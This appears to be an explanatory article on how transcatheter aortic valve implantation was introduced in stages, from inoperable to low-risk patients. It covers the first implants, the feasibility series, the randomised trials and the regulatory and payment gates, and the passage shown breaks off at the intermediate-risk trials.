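# The staged introduction of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, and whether it is a model for releasing AI

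## What is TAVI, and what does it mean to introduce a treatment in stages?

Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI) replaces a diseased heart valve without open-heart surgery. A cardiologist mounts the new valve on the end of a catheter, a long flexible tube, and usually pushes it up to the heart from an artery in the groin. American doctors call the procedure transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR). The first patient received a valve this way in 2002. For years afterwards, doctors offered TAVI only to people too ill for surgery, then extended it group by group to healthier patients. Meanwhile, regulators, insurers and medical societies set conditions on who could have it and who could perform it. That history bears on whether developers could release powerful AI systems the same way, first to a few users under observation and then to more as evidence comes in.

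### Aortic stenosis and surgical valve replacement

The aortic valve sits at the outlet of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and opens with each beat to let blood into the aorta. In aortic stenosis, the valve's opening narrows. The usual cause in adults is calcium, which builds up in the valve's leaflets until they barely move.

In 2012, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, reviewed aortic stenosis when deciding whether to pay for TAVI. According to CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, about five in every 10,000 adults develop the disease. Patients first have a long period without symptoms, when few fall ill or die, and doctors cannot predict how fast the valve will narrow in a given person. Once chest pain, fainting or heart failure appears, patients survive two to three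 years on average, with a high risk of sudden death. No single measurement defines severe stenosis, and some people with a badly narrowed valve feel well, so doctors based treatment mostly on symptoms and monitored patients who had none.

No drug improves the outlook (Steblovnik and Bunc, 2022, *Technical Aspects and Development of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation*), so surgery was for decades the only effective treatment. The surgeon opens the chest, connects the patient to a heart–lung machine that takes over the circulation, cuts out the old valve and sews in a new one. Results are good for most people. According to figures CMS collected, 3% to 4% of patients die around the time of the operation when surgeons replace only the valve, as do about 5% to 6% of patients over 80.

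Yet many patients never had the operation. CMS cited an estimate by Bach and colleagues that a third of patients with severe stenosis had symptoms but no surgery, and the review *From Last Resort to Standard of Care* says around 30% were unable to have it in 2010. High-risk features in the patients, to which Leon and Nikolsky (2010) attributed the gap in *The Next Revolution*, explain only part of it. For many of the untreated patients in Bach's research, objective assessment did not rule surgery out, and they seem to have gone without it because they or their doctors were reluctant. The people who might benefit from TAVI therefore included some who would probably not have survived an operation and others who had simply not had one.

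### How the procedure works

The team first uses a CT scan to measure the ring of tissue around the patient's aortic valve and choose the size of the replacement. In the usual approach, the operator punctures the femoral artery in the groin and inserts a sheath, a tube about 5 to 7 millimetres wide through which the instruments pass. The operator then threads a wire up the aorta, against the flow of blood, and through the narrowed valve into the left ventricle. The delivery catheter slides along this wire, carrying the new valve crimped at its far end. The new valve has leaflets of animal tissue (from the sac around the heart of a cow or pig) inside a collapsible metal frame. The operator uses live X-ray to position the new valve inside the old one, then expands the frame.

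The two main designs differ in that last step. A balloon-expandable valve, such as Edwards Lifesciences' Sapien, sits on a balloon. The team paces the heart at more than about 175 beats a minute, so fast that it briefly almost stops pumping. The operator inflates the balloon for three to five seconds to force the frame open, then deflates it and lets the normal heartbeat return. A self-expanding valve, such as Medtronic's CoreValve or its successor Evolut, has a frame of nitinol, a nickel-titanium alloy that springs back to a set shape at body temperature. The operator draws back a capsule and the frame opens without stopping the circulation. If the position is poor, the operator can pull the frame back into the capsule and try again.

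Neither design removes the old valve. The new frame crushes the old leaflets outwards and is held in place by pressure, without stitches. The review *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation/Replacement (TAVI/TAVR)* reports that early sceptics feared that the displaced leaflets would block the coronary arteries, that crimping would damage the new leaflets and that an unsewn valve would come loose. Alain Cribier, the French cardiologist who performed the first implant, had some evidence that the valve would hold, because a stent expanded in the same position had withstood a pull of up to two kilograms. The fear about the coronary arteries was justified. Steblovnik and Bunc describe blockage of these arteries as an often lethal complication, and operators now take specific measures against it.

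When a patient's leg arteries are unsuitable for the sheath, the operator can go in near the collarbone or through the neck. A surgeon can also make an opening in the tip of the heart or the aorta, but these surgical routes have a higher mortality.

TAVI was at first a more demanding procedure than it is now. A Belgian health technology assessment from 2011, which CMS quoted at length, reported that it took more than four hours on average, under prolonged general anaesthesia. By 2020, the most common form was done through the groin under local anaesthetic and sedation, according to *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement in Young Low-Risk Patients With Severe Aortic Stenosis*, a review by Bocchino, Angelini and colleagues.

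### The main harms

Stroke is the most feared complication. Expanding a frame inside a calcified valve can knock fragments loose, and the blood may carry them to the brain. In French national registries tabulated by Bocchino and colleagues, 2.0% of patients had a stroke in both 2010–2012 and 2013–2015, although deaths in hospital fell from 8.1% to 4.9%. Walter (2026), in *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem*, reports newer registry data showing that the stroke rate has reached a plateau despite better valves and technique. Self-expanding valves, a previous stroke, poor kidney function and access by a route other than the groin were all associated with a higher risk.

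Because the valve is not stitched in place, blood can leak back into the heart through gaps where lumps of calcium stop the frame from fitting closely. Mild leaks are common. Patients with moderate or worse leaks are more likely to die, return to hospital or need another procedure within two years. Manufacturers have since added a skirt of fabric or tissue around the base of the frame to close the gaps.

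Some patients need a permanent pacemaker after TAVI because the heart's electrical wiring runs just beneath the valve, where the frame can press on it and slow the heartbeat. Steblovnik and Bunc give pacemaker rates of 17.4% for Medtronic's self-expanding valves and 6.5% for the balloon-expandable Sapien 3. Designers face a trade-off because the outward force that seals the valve also injures the wiring.

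Vascular injury means damage to the arteries the catheter passes through. The early sheaths were 7 to 8 millimetres wide, and *Simplification and optimization of transcatheter aortic valve implantation* links the size of the first systems to frequent vascular complications. In Germany's national registry, 7.8% of intermediate-risk patients had such a complication in 2012–2014, compared with 2.2% of low-risk patients in 2014–2015. Smaller equipment probably explains some of that drop, but the second group was also healthier.

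Surgery also causes harm. Among the same intermediate-risk German patients, 59.6% of those who had surgery bled enough to need a transfusion, compared with 22.1% after TAVI. Comparing the two treatments therefore means weighing different kinds of harm, as well as durability, or how long each valve lasts. Durability matters much more to a patient of 65 than to one of 90.

### Surgical risk and the order of admission

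A surgical risk score estimates a patient's chance of dying within 30 days of open-heart surgery. Doctors mostly use the score of the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS), an American professional body, and the European EuroSCORE. On the STS score, a predicted mortality above 8% counts as high risk, 4% to 8% as intermediate and below 4% as low, although the cut-offs varied between trials.

The fourth class, inoperable or extreme risk, depends more on surgeons' judgement than on any number. In the PARTNER trials, the first randomised trials of TAVI, the mean STS score was 11.2% for inoperable patients and 11.8% for high-risk patients whom surgeons were still willing to operate on. The score did not separate the two groups, and the Belgian assessors concluded that the distinction "essentially relies on the clinical feeling of the physicians involved".

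The two scores can also differ widely. For those same high-risk patients, the EuroSCORE was 29.3%, more than double the STS figure. Both scores are based on the records of people who had surgery, and Bocchino and colleagues report that the scores predict poorly in people who have TAVI.

The classes were rough, but they set the order in which patients received TAVI, starting with inoperable patients and moving to those at high, then intermediate, then low risk. Cardiologists had done the reverse when they began to open narrowed coronary arteries by catheter, starting with carefully selected low-risk patients and moving on to harder cases later. TAVI started with inoperable patients because they had less to lose. They had no effective alternative and perhaps two years to live, so even a crude device with serious side effects could be the better choice. A low-risk patient could have a well-understood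 operation with a small chance of death, so a new treatment had to do very well to justify forgoing surgery.

A weakness of starting with the sickest patients is that success in them is weak evidence of success in the healthiest. People of 83 with several other illnesses seldom live long enough to show whether a valve wears out. Moving to lower-risk patients did not bring in many young ones either. Between the first PARTNER trial and the low-risk PARTNER 3 trial, the mean STS score fell from 11.2% to 1.9%, but the mean age fell only from 83 to 73.

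### What trials and registries can show

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in their treatment, so a difference in outcome is good evidence that the treatment caused it. But the organisers choose the patients and hospitals, and results elsewhere may be worse. The first question CMS set for the American registry was how outcomes outside a study compare with those in the pivotal trials, on which regulators base approval.

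A registry records every patient treated, so it can reveal rare harms, differences between hospitals and changes over the years. It is a poor guide to which of two treatments is better, because doctors have already chosen who gets which. In Italy's OBSERVANT registry, 65.2% of TAVI patients under 65 died within five years, compared with 9.3% of surgery patients in the same age group. The TAVI patients under 65 also fared worse than those aged 75 to 79, of whom 55.2% died. The valve almost certainly did not cause such a large gap between TAVI and surgery. These patients were treated in 2010–2012, when a person under 65 would generally have had TAVI only if other illnesses made surgery too dangerous. Statisticians can compare patients with similar recorded traits, but those patients may still differ in ways that were not recorded.

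Many TAVI trials test for non-inferiority, meaning that TAVI is not worse than surgery by more than a margin fixed in advance. TAVI passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in bad outcomes (the rate after TAVI minus the rate after surgery) lies below the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, the rates are 12% after TAVI and 11% after surgery, and the interval runs from −2 to +4 points. TAVI passes, even though the data are compatible with four extra bad outcomes per hundred patients. A treatment can also fail when the observed difference is small. In the SCOPE II trial, which compared two self-expanding valves in 796 patients, the rates differed by only 1.8 points, but the newer valve failed because the uncertainty was too great to exclude a difference beyond the margin.

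A composite endpoint counts any of several events as one outcome. More patients have an event, so a smaller trial can detect a difference, but a death then counts the same as a hospital admission. HealthDay's *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Can Be Delayed Until After TAVR in Some Patients* (2026) describes a trial in 466 TAVI patients who also had coronary artery disease. Doctors either treated the coronary arteries before TAVI or left them untreated. Death, heart attack, stroke or significant bleeding occurred in 25.8% of the treated group and 24.1% of the untreated group, which met the threshold for non-inferiority. Major bleeding, counted separately, occurred in 14.8% of the treated group and 6.2% of the untreated group.

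One component of a combined outcome can also account for the whole difference between groups. In PROGRESS, an Edwards trial in moderate stenosis, 16.7% of TAVI patients died or had a heart failure event within two years, against 23.9% of those under observation, according to RTTNews' *Edwards' TAVR Cuts Risk Of Death Or Heart Failure Events* (2026). For heart failure events alone, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%. That difference is 8.2 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the combined outcome, so on these numbers deaths without a heart failure event contributed nothing to the benefit.

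### The five gates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admits high-risk devices through premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance, usually from a pivotal trial, that a device is safe and effective for a stated group of patients. Under the European rules in force when TAVI arrived, a device could receive a CE mark without a randomised comparison with surgery, as long as a certifying body was satisfied that it was safe and performed as its manufacturer intended.

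Approval lets a company sell a valve, but it does not by itself determine which hospitals may implant it or whether anyone will find out how the patients fared. A staged introduction adds conditions, or gates, that must be met before the treatment can be used more widely, and TAVI had five kinds of gates.

The first gate concerns patients. Regulators set it through the indication, the group for whom they approve a device, and use outside that group is off-label. This gate can exclude people who are too ill as well as people who are too healthy. The FDA's first approval, for example, excluded patients whose other illnesses would cancel the benefit of a new valve. The FDA has since widened the indication considerably. *New Horizons in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* dates the approval for low-risk patients without symptoms to May 2025.

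A second gate applies to operators, who need relevant experience and must work in a heart team that includes at least a cardiac surgeon and an interventional cardiologist (a specialist in catheter procedures). A third applies to centres, and may, for instance, limit TAVI to hospitals that also perform heart valve surgery. The data gate requires those hospitals to report every TAVI patient to a registry. According to CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, the STS and the American College of Cardiology jointly own the registry that Medicare recognises.

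The last gate is payment, since an insurer can refuse to pay unless the hospital has met the other conditions. Medicare set such conditions in 2012 under a policy called coverage with evidence development. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, eased the requirements for the number of procedures performed in 2019, as the legal news service JD Supra reported. It opened a new review in December 2025, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*.

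Each gate can change independently of the others. According to Circle Cardiovascular Imaging (2026), a company that sells planning software to TAVI hospitals, CMS ended that review by extending coverage to patients without symptoms on condition of further data collection, and by dropping that condition for patients with symptoms. Three professional societies responded by stressing the essential role of registries (American College of Cardiology, *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026).

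Introducing a treatment in stages also harms the patients who have to wait for it. For a patient who has symptoms and cannot have surgery, waiting a year for an approval or for a qualified hospital nearby could take up a third or more of their remaining life.

### Main dates

The dates given for trials are those of publication.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | Alain Cribier implants the first valve in a patient, in Rouen, France | *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation/Replacement (TAVI/TAVR)* (year) |
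| 2010 | PARTNER B, in inoperable patients | Bocchino and colleagues |
| 2011 | PARTNER A, in high-risk patients | Bocchino and colleagues |
| 2 November 2011 | FDA approves the first TAVI device in the United States | CMS |
| 1 May 2012 | Medicare sets its conditions for payment | CMS |
| 2016 | PARTNER 2A, in intermediate-risk patients | Bocchino and colleagues |
| 2019 | PARTNER 3 and Evolut Low Risk, in low-risk patients | Bocchino and colleagues |
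| 21 June 2019 | Medicare revises its conditions | JD Supra |
| May 2025 | FDA approves TAVI for patients without symptoms | *New Horizons in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* |
| 10 September 2026 | Medicare announces its second revision | Circle Cardiovascular Imaging |
| November 2026 | PROGRESS, in moderate stenosis | RTTNews |

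## How were the first patients chosen, and what did treating them show?

### Work before 2002

TAVI grew out of an earlier catheter treatment, balloon valvuloplasty, in which a balloon stretches open a narrowed aortic valve. Alain Cribier first performed it in 1985. Cribier (2016) recalled in *The development of transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR)* that surgeons then regarded an age over 75 as a reason not to operate. Hospitals in Europe and the United States used the balloon treatment on thousands of patients, but the valves soon narrowed again. According to Singh and Tuzcu (2008), in *Percutaneous treatment of aortic valve stenosis*, symptoms returned in most patients within months to a year, and 14% of the 600 or more patients in an American registry died within 30 days.

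A metal stent might hold the valve open, but it would crush the old leaflets, so it would need a new valve inside it. Henning Rud Andersen, a Danish cardiologist, had already built such a device. After hearing a lecture on coronary stents in 1989, he sewed a pig's aortic valve into a metal stent and implanted it in a pig by catheter. Every device company he showed it to turned him down, according to the short history *Transcatheter valve implantation for aortic stenosis*.

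Cribier's team tested the idea in 1994 by expanding stents inside the calcified valves of 12 human hearts at autopsy. The stents opened all 12 valves to a full circle, and the team worked out how tall a frame could be without touching neighbouring structures. Companies still refused to back the idea. Their experts predicted stroke, leakage and heart block, all of which became main harms of TAVI. In 1999 Cribier, the American cardiologist Martin Leon and two engineers founded their own company, Percutaneous Valve Technologies.

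Starting in 2000, the team implanted more than 100 replacement valves in sheep. Sheep have healthy aortic valves with no calcium to grip the frame, and many of the replacements placed there slipped within 15 days. To follow a replacement for five months, the team had to implant it further down the aorta. Tests in sheep could show that the replacement kept working in circulating blood, but the team had to treat a living patient to learn whether it would hold in a calcified valve while the heart was beating.

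### The first patient

That patient was a 57-year-old man who arrived in Rouen in April 2002 in cardiogenic shock: his heart could no longer pump enough blood to his organs. Its main chamber expelled about 12% of its blood with each beat, while a healthy one expels more than half. He also had silicosis, chronic pancreatitis and a leg that was losing its blood supply, and had lost part of a lung to cancer surgery. Surgeons had declined to replace his valve. An emergency valvuloplasty helped only briefly, and Cribier's team, after long discussion with Leon, chose him as the first case (European Society of Cardiology).

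The team had planned to go in through the femoral artery, but the bypass graft to one leg had blocked and the arteries of the other were badly diseased. They used the femoral vein instead. From there the catheter went up into the right side of the heart, through a hole the operators made in the wall between the upper chambers, down through the mitral valve into the left ventricle, and out through the aortic valve.

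Cribier's 2002 case report, *Percutaneous transcatheter implantation of an aortic valve prosthesis for calcific aortic stenosis*, reports that the valve sat where the team intended, did not block the coronary arteries and leaked slightly around its edge. Four months later it was still working satisfactorily, and the heart failure had not returned. But the patient's leg got worse, and surgeons amputated it. The wound did not heal, infection followed, and he died 17 weeks after the implant.

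One success was enough to prove that the operation was possible. It gave no idea of how often it would work.

### The early series

*Early Experience With Percutaneous Transcatheter Implantation of Heart Valve Prosthesis* (Cribier, Eltchaninoff and colleagues, 2004) describes this man and the next five patients. Surgeons had turned down all six. One had breast cancer that had spread to her lungs and bones, another had rectal cancer, and a man of 91 had been bedridden for more than a month. Five of the six valves stayed in place, and the average valve opening in those patients grew from 0.49 to 1.66 square centimetres. The second patient died soon after the attempt. An earlier valvuloplasty had torn his valve, and his heart pushed the new valve, still on its balloon, into the aorta. Within 18 weeks, three more patients had died of causes that the team classed as non-cardiac.

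The Rouen group then ran two feasibility studies, I-REVIVE and RECAST, between 2003 and 2005. They admitted 36 patients, each of whom two heart surgeons had assessed and rejected, and attempted the procedure in 33. In *Bioprothèse aortique implantée par voie percutanée*, Eltchaninoff, Tron and colleagues (2008) counted six deaths from the procedure within a month and ten from non-cardiac causes within six months, so nearly half the patients had died by six months. Cribier, Eltchaninoff and colleagues (2006) had stated in an earlier paper on the same series, *Treatment of calcific aortic stenosis with the percutaneous heart valve*, that no deaths were device-related. Both statements can be true, because the procedure can kill a patient even if the valve itself works. The absence of device-related deaths is therefore a poor guide for a patient deciding whether to have the procedure.

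Two other groups soon published results. In Vancouver, Webb, Pasupati and colleagues treated 50 patients with the Rouen valve, inserted through the artery (*Percutaneous transarterial aortic valve replacement in selected high-risk patients with aortic stenosis*, 2007). Doctors in Siegburg, Germany, tested the rival self-expanding valve (*Percutaneous implantation of the CoreValve self-expanding valve prosthesis in high-risk patients*, 2006). A larger study then tested the valve's next two versions (*Percutaneous aortic valve replacement for severe aortic stenosis in high-risk patients*, 2007).

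| Series | Patients attempted | Route | Procedural success | Early deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen, first six | 6 | Vein | 5 of 6 | 3 within four weeks | Cribier and colleagues |
| I-REVIVE and RECAST | 33 | Mostly vein | 27 of 33 | 6 from the procedure within a month | Eltchaninoff and colleagues |
| Vancouver | 50 | Artery | 86% | 12% at 30 days | Webb and colleagues |
| CoreValve, first version | 25 | Artery | 84% | 20% in hospital | Siegburg study |
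| CoreValve, later versions | 86 | Artery | 74% | 12% at 30 days | CoreValve study of 2007 |
| Sapien, first 100 compassionate cases | 100 | Artery (74), tip of the heart (26) | 91% | 15% at 30 days | Singh and Tuzcu |

The success rates are only roughly comparable because they depend on how success is defined. In the 86-patient study, doctors implanted the valve successfully in 88% of cases, but the rate of procedural success, a stricter measure, was 74%.

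None of these series had a control group, so investigators compared the death rate with the rate predicted by a surgical risk score. In Webb's series 12% of patients died, compared with a EuroSCORE prediction of 28%. But if the STS score was as far below the EuroSCORE as it was in PARTNER's high-risk patients, it would have predicted about 11%, and the apparent advantage disappears. In Siegburg 20% of patients died before leaving hospital, which was higher than even the EuroSCORE's median prediction of 11%.

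### How failures changed the method

The vein's great advantage was that it could take a sheath 8 millimetres wide without much risk of damage. Inside the heart, however, the guidewire had to keep a wide loop in the left ventricle. If the loop tightened, the wire pulled on the mitral valve and held it open, blood poured backwards, and these frail patients collapsed. Hanzel and O'Neill's *Complications of percutaneous aortic valve replacement* also describes two early patients who died after the bare wire cut the mitral valve. Operators afterwards kept the wire covered with a catheter, and the cuts stopped.

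William O'Neill saw these problems first-hand as principal investigator of REVIVAL, the first American feasibility study. Edwards Lifesciences, which had bought Percutaneous Valve Technologies in 2004, started the study in January 2005 and halted it in June. According to FDAnews' *Edwards Lifesciences Delays Heart Valve Trials*, the company acknowledged that "more than one" of the first ten patients had died and that others had serious complications. Edwards called the halt voluntary and notified the FDA. It said the American cases, done through the vein, were more complex and had worse outcomes than Canadian cases done through the artery.

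When Edwards Lifesciences announced the restart that December, its press release mentioned a "voluntary suspension" and a better delivery system but no longer mentioned the deaths. A Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, *Edwards Is Approved to Restart Heart Valve Trial*, gave both the difficult route and the deaths as reasons for the suspension.

The FDA let the study resume with 20 patients at three hospitals, using the artery route and a larger valve. It later allowed 35 more. A financial analyst quoted in Medical Device Daily saw this as a vote of confidence, since Edwards had first had to show the agency its data on the 20. This was staged introduction on a small scale, with the FDA setting a fixed number of patients and reviewing their results before allowing more.

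In Rouen, the artery route succeeded in only four of seven attempts, because the team had no delivery catheter made for it. Edwards then developed one whose tip the operator could bend round the arch of the aorta. Webb, Chandavimol and colleagues (2006), in *Percutaneous aortic valve implantation retrograde from the femoral artery*, used it in 18 patients and succeeded in 14. The first two patients suffered damage to the artery that carries blood from the aorta towards the leg, after which the team screened patients' arteries more carefully and saw no more such injuries. Across the 50 Vancouver patients, success rose from 76% in the first half to 96% in the second, and deaths within 30 days fell from four to two. Singh and Tuzcu attributed both changes to a learning curve, which is plausible, but neither change was statistically significant.

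The first Siegburg patients had a general anaesthetic and a machine supporting their circulation. After CoreValve's engineers shrank the catheter from 7 to 6 millimetres, doctors could do without both, and without a surgical cut in the groin. Procedural success was 69% in the 36 patients treated with the smaller catheter and 78% in the 50 treated with the larger one, but with so few patients the difference may be chance.

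Some patients had leg arteries too narrow or diseased for any of these devices. For them, surgeons in Leipzig and Vancouver developed an approach through the tip of the heart, in which the valve enters through a small cut between the ribs and a puncture in the left ventricle. This extended TAVI to people with leg arteries like the first patient's, but the need for a general anaesthetic and chest drains made it less attractive.

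### Was it right to start with patients who had no alternative?

The case for doing so, that these patients had less to lose, depends on how dangerous the procedure was. About 18% of the patients in whom the Rouen team attempted it in I-REVIVE and RECAST died from it within a month. That risk would have been indefensible for someone fit enough for surgery, but it could be reasonable for someone in end-stage heart failure whom two surgeons had refused. By December 2006, ten patients had gone two or three years without symptoms, and Cribier later reported one who lived six and a half years.

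The choice of patients also limited what doctors could learn. They could tell at once that the treatment opened the valve, since nothing else makes a calcified valve three times wider within hours. But they could not tell from the Rouen series whether it helped patients live longer, because ten patients died of other illnesses within six months and there was no untreated group for comparison. They needed the randomised PARTNER trial to find that out.

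Sorting the deaths by cause does not solve the problem, because the treatment may have contributed to a death counted as non-cardiac. The fourth Rouen patient died at two weeks of bleeding from a rectal cancer he had before the implant, and the team counted his death as non-cardiac. But the standard treatment after the implant included aspirin and clopidogrel, with heparin in hospital, and all three make bleeding worse, so the treatment may have hastened his death.

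Very sick patients can also make a device look worse than it is. The first man's diseased arteries forced the team to use the more dangerous route, and the second man's torn valve gave the frame too little to hold. Fitter patients would probably have survived some of the complications that killed the early ones, so the early death rates may well overstate the danger to healthier patients.

Testing the valve in such sick patients biased the evidence on durability in its favour, because they might die before it failed. Cribier and colleagues had run the valve through 200 million cycles on a test bench, equivalent to five years, but wrote that patients with so many other fatal conditions were unlikely to survive long. They also warned that a severe leak might do harm over time. Five of the 27 patients with a successful implant in I-REVIVE and RECAST had a substantial leak.

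Within about five years of the first implant, and before any randomised trial had reported, the criterion for treatment had widened from "no alternative" to "high risk". The 2007 CoreValve study admitted people aged 75 or over with a EuroSCORE of at least 15%. Surgeons in PARTNER were willing to operate on patients whose scores averaged 29%, so some of the CoreValve patients could perhaps have had surgery. Both valves had their CE marks by the end of 2007.

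### Consent when the alternative is death

The hospital's ethics committee in Rouen approved each of the first six implants separately, and the patients and their closest relatives all gave informed consent. Cribier and colleagues did not describe what the team told them. Three of the six patients were in cardiogenic shock, a state in which few people can weigh an experimental procedure, so the relatives' agreement may have mattered a good deal.

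Patients with no good option can still give valid consent. People facing death often agree to dangerous operations, and withholding this one would not have made them safer. The bigger problem is that a desperate patient is likely to see the procedure as a rescue when it is partly an experiment. The Rouen doctors described it both ways. In 2004 they called I-REVIVE a pilot clinical trial that would help refine the technique, and later they wrote that they had included its patients for purely compassionate reasons. It was presumably both, but a patient who hears only about the compassionate reasons may expect more from the procedure than the doctors do.

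Patients could also lose more than time. Someone with weeks to live might prefer to spend them at home, and a failed implant would prevent that. For the woman with widespread breast cancer, relief from breathlessness was a real benefit and perhaps the only one available. The FDA's first approval would probably have excluded her.

Cribier and Leon both owned stock in the company that made the valve, as the 2004 paper disclosed. They also chose the first patient together. A sick man could hardly judge how far their stake in the company affected the advice he received, so he had to rely on people with less to gain to protect him. The ethics committee was one check and the surgeons' refusal to operate was another, although two heart surgeons from the same hospital co-wrote the paper.

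## What did the randomised trials show as they moved from inoperable to low-risk patients?

Investigators ran randomised trials to find out whether TAVI helped patients live longer. They compared it with medical care in inoperable patients and with surgery in operable ones.

The trials overlapped more than the approvals did. Investigators began enrolling inoperable and high-risk patients on the same day in May 2007. They began enrolling low-risk patients in March 2016, a month before the first large intermediate-risk trial reported. The FDA still waited for results in each group before it extended approval to that group.

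| Trial (year of publication) | Surgical risk | Patients | Average age | Average STS score | Main outcome | TAVI | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER 1B (2010) | Inoperable | 358 | 83 | 11.6% | Death, one year | 30.7% | 50.7% (medical care) |
| PARTNER 1A (2011) | High | 699 | 84 | 11.8% | Death, one year | 24.2% | 26.8% (surgery) |
| CoreValve US (2014) | High | 795 | 83 | 7.4% | Death, one year | 14.2% | 19.1% (surgery) |
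| PARTNER 2A (2016) | Intermediate | 2,032 | 82 | 5.8% | Death or disabling stroke, two years | 19.3% | 21.1% (surgery) |
| SURTAVI (2017) | Intermediate | 1,746 | 80 | 4.5% | Death or disabling stroke, two years | 12.6% | 14.0% (surgery) |
| PARTNER 3 (2019) | Low | 1,000 | 73 | 1.9% | Death, stroke or rehospitalisation, one year | 8.5% | 15.1% (surgery) |
| Evolut Low Risk (2019) | Low | 1,468 | 74 | 1.9% | Death or disabling stroke, two years | 5.3% | 6.7% (surgery) |
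| UK TAVI (2022) | Low to intermediate | 913 | 81 | 2.6% | Death, one year | 4.6% | 6.6% (surgery) |
| DEDICATE (2024) | Low to intermediate | 1,414 | 74 | 1.8% | Death or stroke, one year | 5.4% | 10.0% (surgery) |
| NOTION-2 (2024) | Low | 370 | 71 | 1.1% | Death, stroke or rehospitalisation, one year | 10.2% | 7.1% (surgery) |

### Inoperable patients

PARTNER 1B was the half of the first PARTNER trial that enrolled patients whom surgeons had refused. *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (Leon, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports that at least two surgeons had to agree that an operation carried a 50% or higher chance of death within 30 days or of serious irreversible harm. The patients' mean STS score was much lower, at 11.6%, because many had problems that the score missed, such as a heavily calcified aorta (about 15%) or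 frailty (23%).

The control group received standard medical care, which included balloon valvuloplasty for 84% of patients. That treatment had disappointed cardiologists in the 1980s, and it did no better in this trial. Half the control group died within a year, compared with 30.7% of the TAVI group.

In the first month, 5.0% of TAVI patients and 2.8% of control patients died, a difference that could easily be chance. TAVI also caused early harm. Within 30 days, 5.0% of TAVI patients had a major stroke and 16.2% had a major vascular complication, compared with 1.1% of controls for each. The benefit came over the following months and outweighed the strokes. At one year, 33.0% of the TAVI group had died or had a major stroke, compared with 51.3% of the controls. Among survivors, a quarter still had severe symptoms after TAVI, compared with 58% under standard care.

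The survival gain was still present at five years, although these patients remained very ill. By then, 71.8% of the TAVI group and 93.6% of the control group had died, according to *Recent advances in aortic valve replacement for aortic stenosis*.

A 20-point difference in deaths is hard to explain without some benefit from TAVI, but it may overstate that benefit because the control patients were somewhat sicker at the start. Chronic lung disease affected 52.5% of them, compared with 41.3% of the TAVI group. *TAVI—thick on technology but thin on evidence* gives more troubling results from a small extension of the trial, in which investigators randomised 90 more inoperable patients under a "continued access" scheme. After a year, 34.3% of the 41 TAVI patients had died, compared with 21.6% of the 49 controls.

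With so few patients, TAVI's worse result could be chance. The TAVI death rate was also close to the one in the main trial. Surprisingly, the controls' death rate was less than half that of the earlier controls. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, so they were probably healthier or better treated. Combining the two sets of patients gives death rates of roughly 31% with TAVI and 44% without, so TAVI's advantage is still large but shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 13.

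The FDA had the extension data by July 2011 and approved the Sapien valve for inoperable patients that November. After PARTNER 1B, doctors could hardly ask more inoperable patients to accept a control group in which half would die, so Medtronic's study of CoreValve in such patients had no control group. Its investigators compared the rate of death or major stroke at one year, 26%, with a target of 43% derived from earlier studies. Medtronic could rely partly on what had been established by the randomised trial that Sapien's manufacturer had to run, and the FDA approved CoreValve for inoperable patients in January 2014.

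### High-risk patients and the meaning of a margin

High-risk patients could still have surgery, so TAVI had to match a treatment that worked. *Transcatheter versus Surgical Aortic-Valve Replacement in High-Risk Patients* (Smith, Leon and colleagues, 2011) reports the PARTNER 1A trial, which was designed to show that TAVI was non-inferior to surgery, with a margin of 7.5 percentage points in the death rate at one year.

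The margin of 7.5 percentage points allowed for a true excess of up to 75 deaths per 1,000 patients treated, or about 26 among the 348 patients in the TAVI group.

However, TAVI could not have passed with 26 extra deaths in the trial itself, because the whole confidence interval had to lie below the margin. The upper end of the interval was 5.6 points above the observed difference. With an interval that wide, TAVI could have passed with an observed excess of at most about 1.9 points, or roughly six deaths.

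Fewer patients died after TAVI (24.2%) than after surgery (26.8%). The upper end of the confidence interval was an excess of 3.0 points with TAVI, well below the allowed margin, so the data were compatible with at most about ten extra deaths among the 348.

The margin may have been too generous. The investigators expected 32% of surgical patients to die within a year, so a margin of 7.5 points allowed almost a quarter more deaths with TAVI. In the margin's favour, TAVI had cut deaths by 20 points in inoperable patients. If surgery helped high-risk patients as much, a treatment 7.5 points worse would still keep more than half of the benefit. But a patient who can have either treatment would need a good reason to accept the worse one.

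Surgery and TAVI caused different kinds of harm. Within 30 days, 19.5% of surgical patients had major bleeding, about twice the rate after TAVI, and new atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) was also more common after surgery. TAVI patients had more vascular injuries, and 8.3% had a stroke or transient ischaemic attack within a year, compared with 4.3% of surgical patients. Smith and colleagues concluded that TAVI was an alternative for carefully selected high-risk patients, and noted that its risks, especially stroke, were less well understood.

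Of the 351 patients assigned to surgery, 38 did not have the operation, mostly because they withdrew or decided against it. Only four patients assigned to TAVI did not have it. Later trials had a similar imbalance, and the main analyses of both low-risk trials counted only patients whose procedure had begun.

In the CoreValve US trial, which used the same margin, 14.2% of TAVI patients had died after a year, compared with 19.1% of surgical patients, a statistically significant difference. By five years the difference had disappeared, and about 55% of each group had died. In PARTNER 1A, deaths by five years were slightly more common after TAVI (67.8% against 62.4%). The FDA extended Sapien's approval to high-risk patients in October 2012 and CoreValve's in June 2014.

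### Intermediate-risk patients

PARTNER 2A was the largest of the trials, with 2,032 patients at 57 American and Canadian centres. The patients were 82 on average, almost as old as those in PARTNER 1A, but their STS scores were about half as high. They received a newer valve, the Sapien XT, which had a thinner frame and a narrower delivery catheter.

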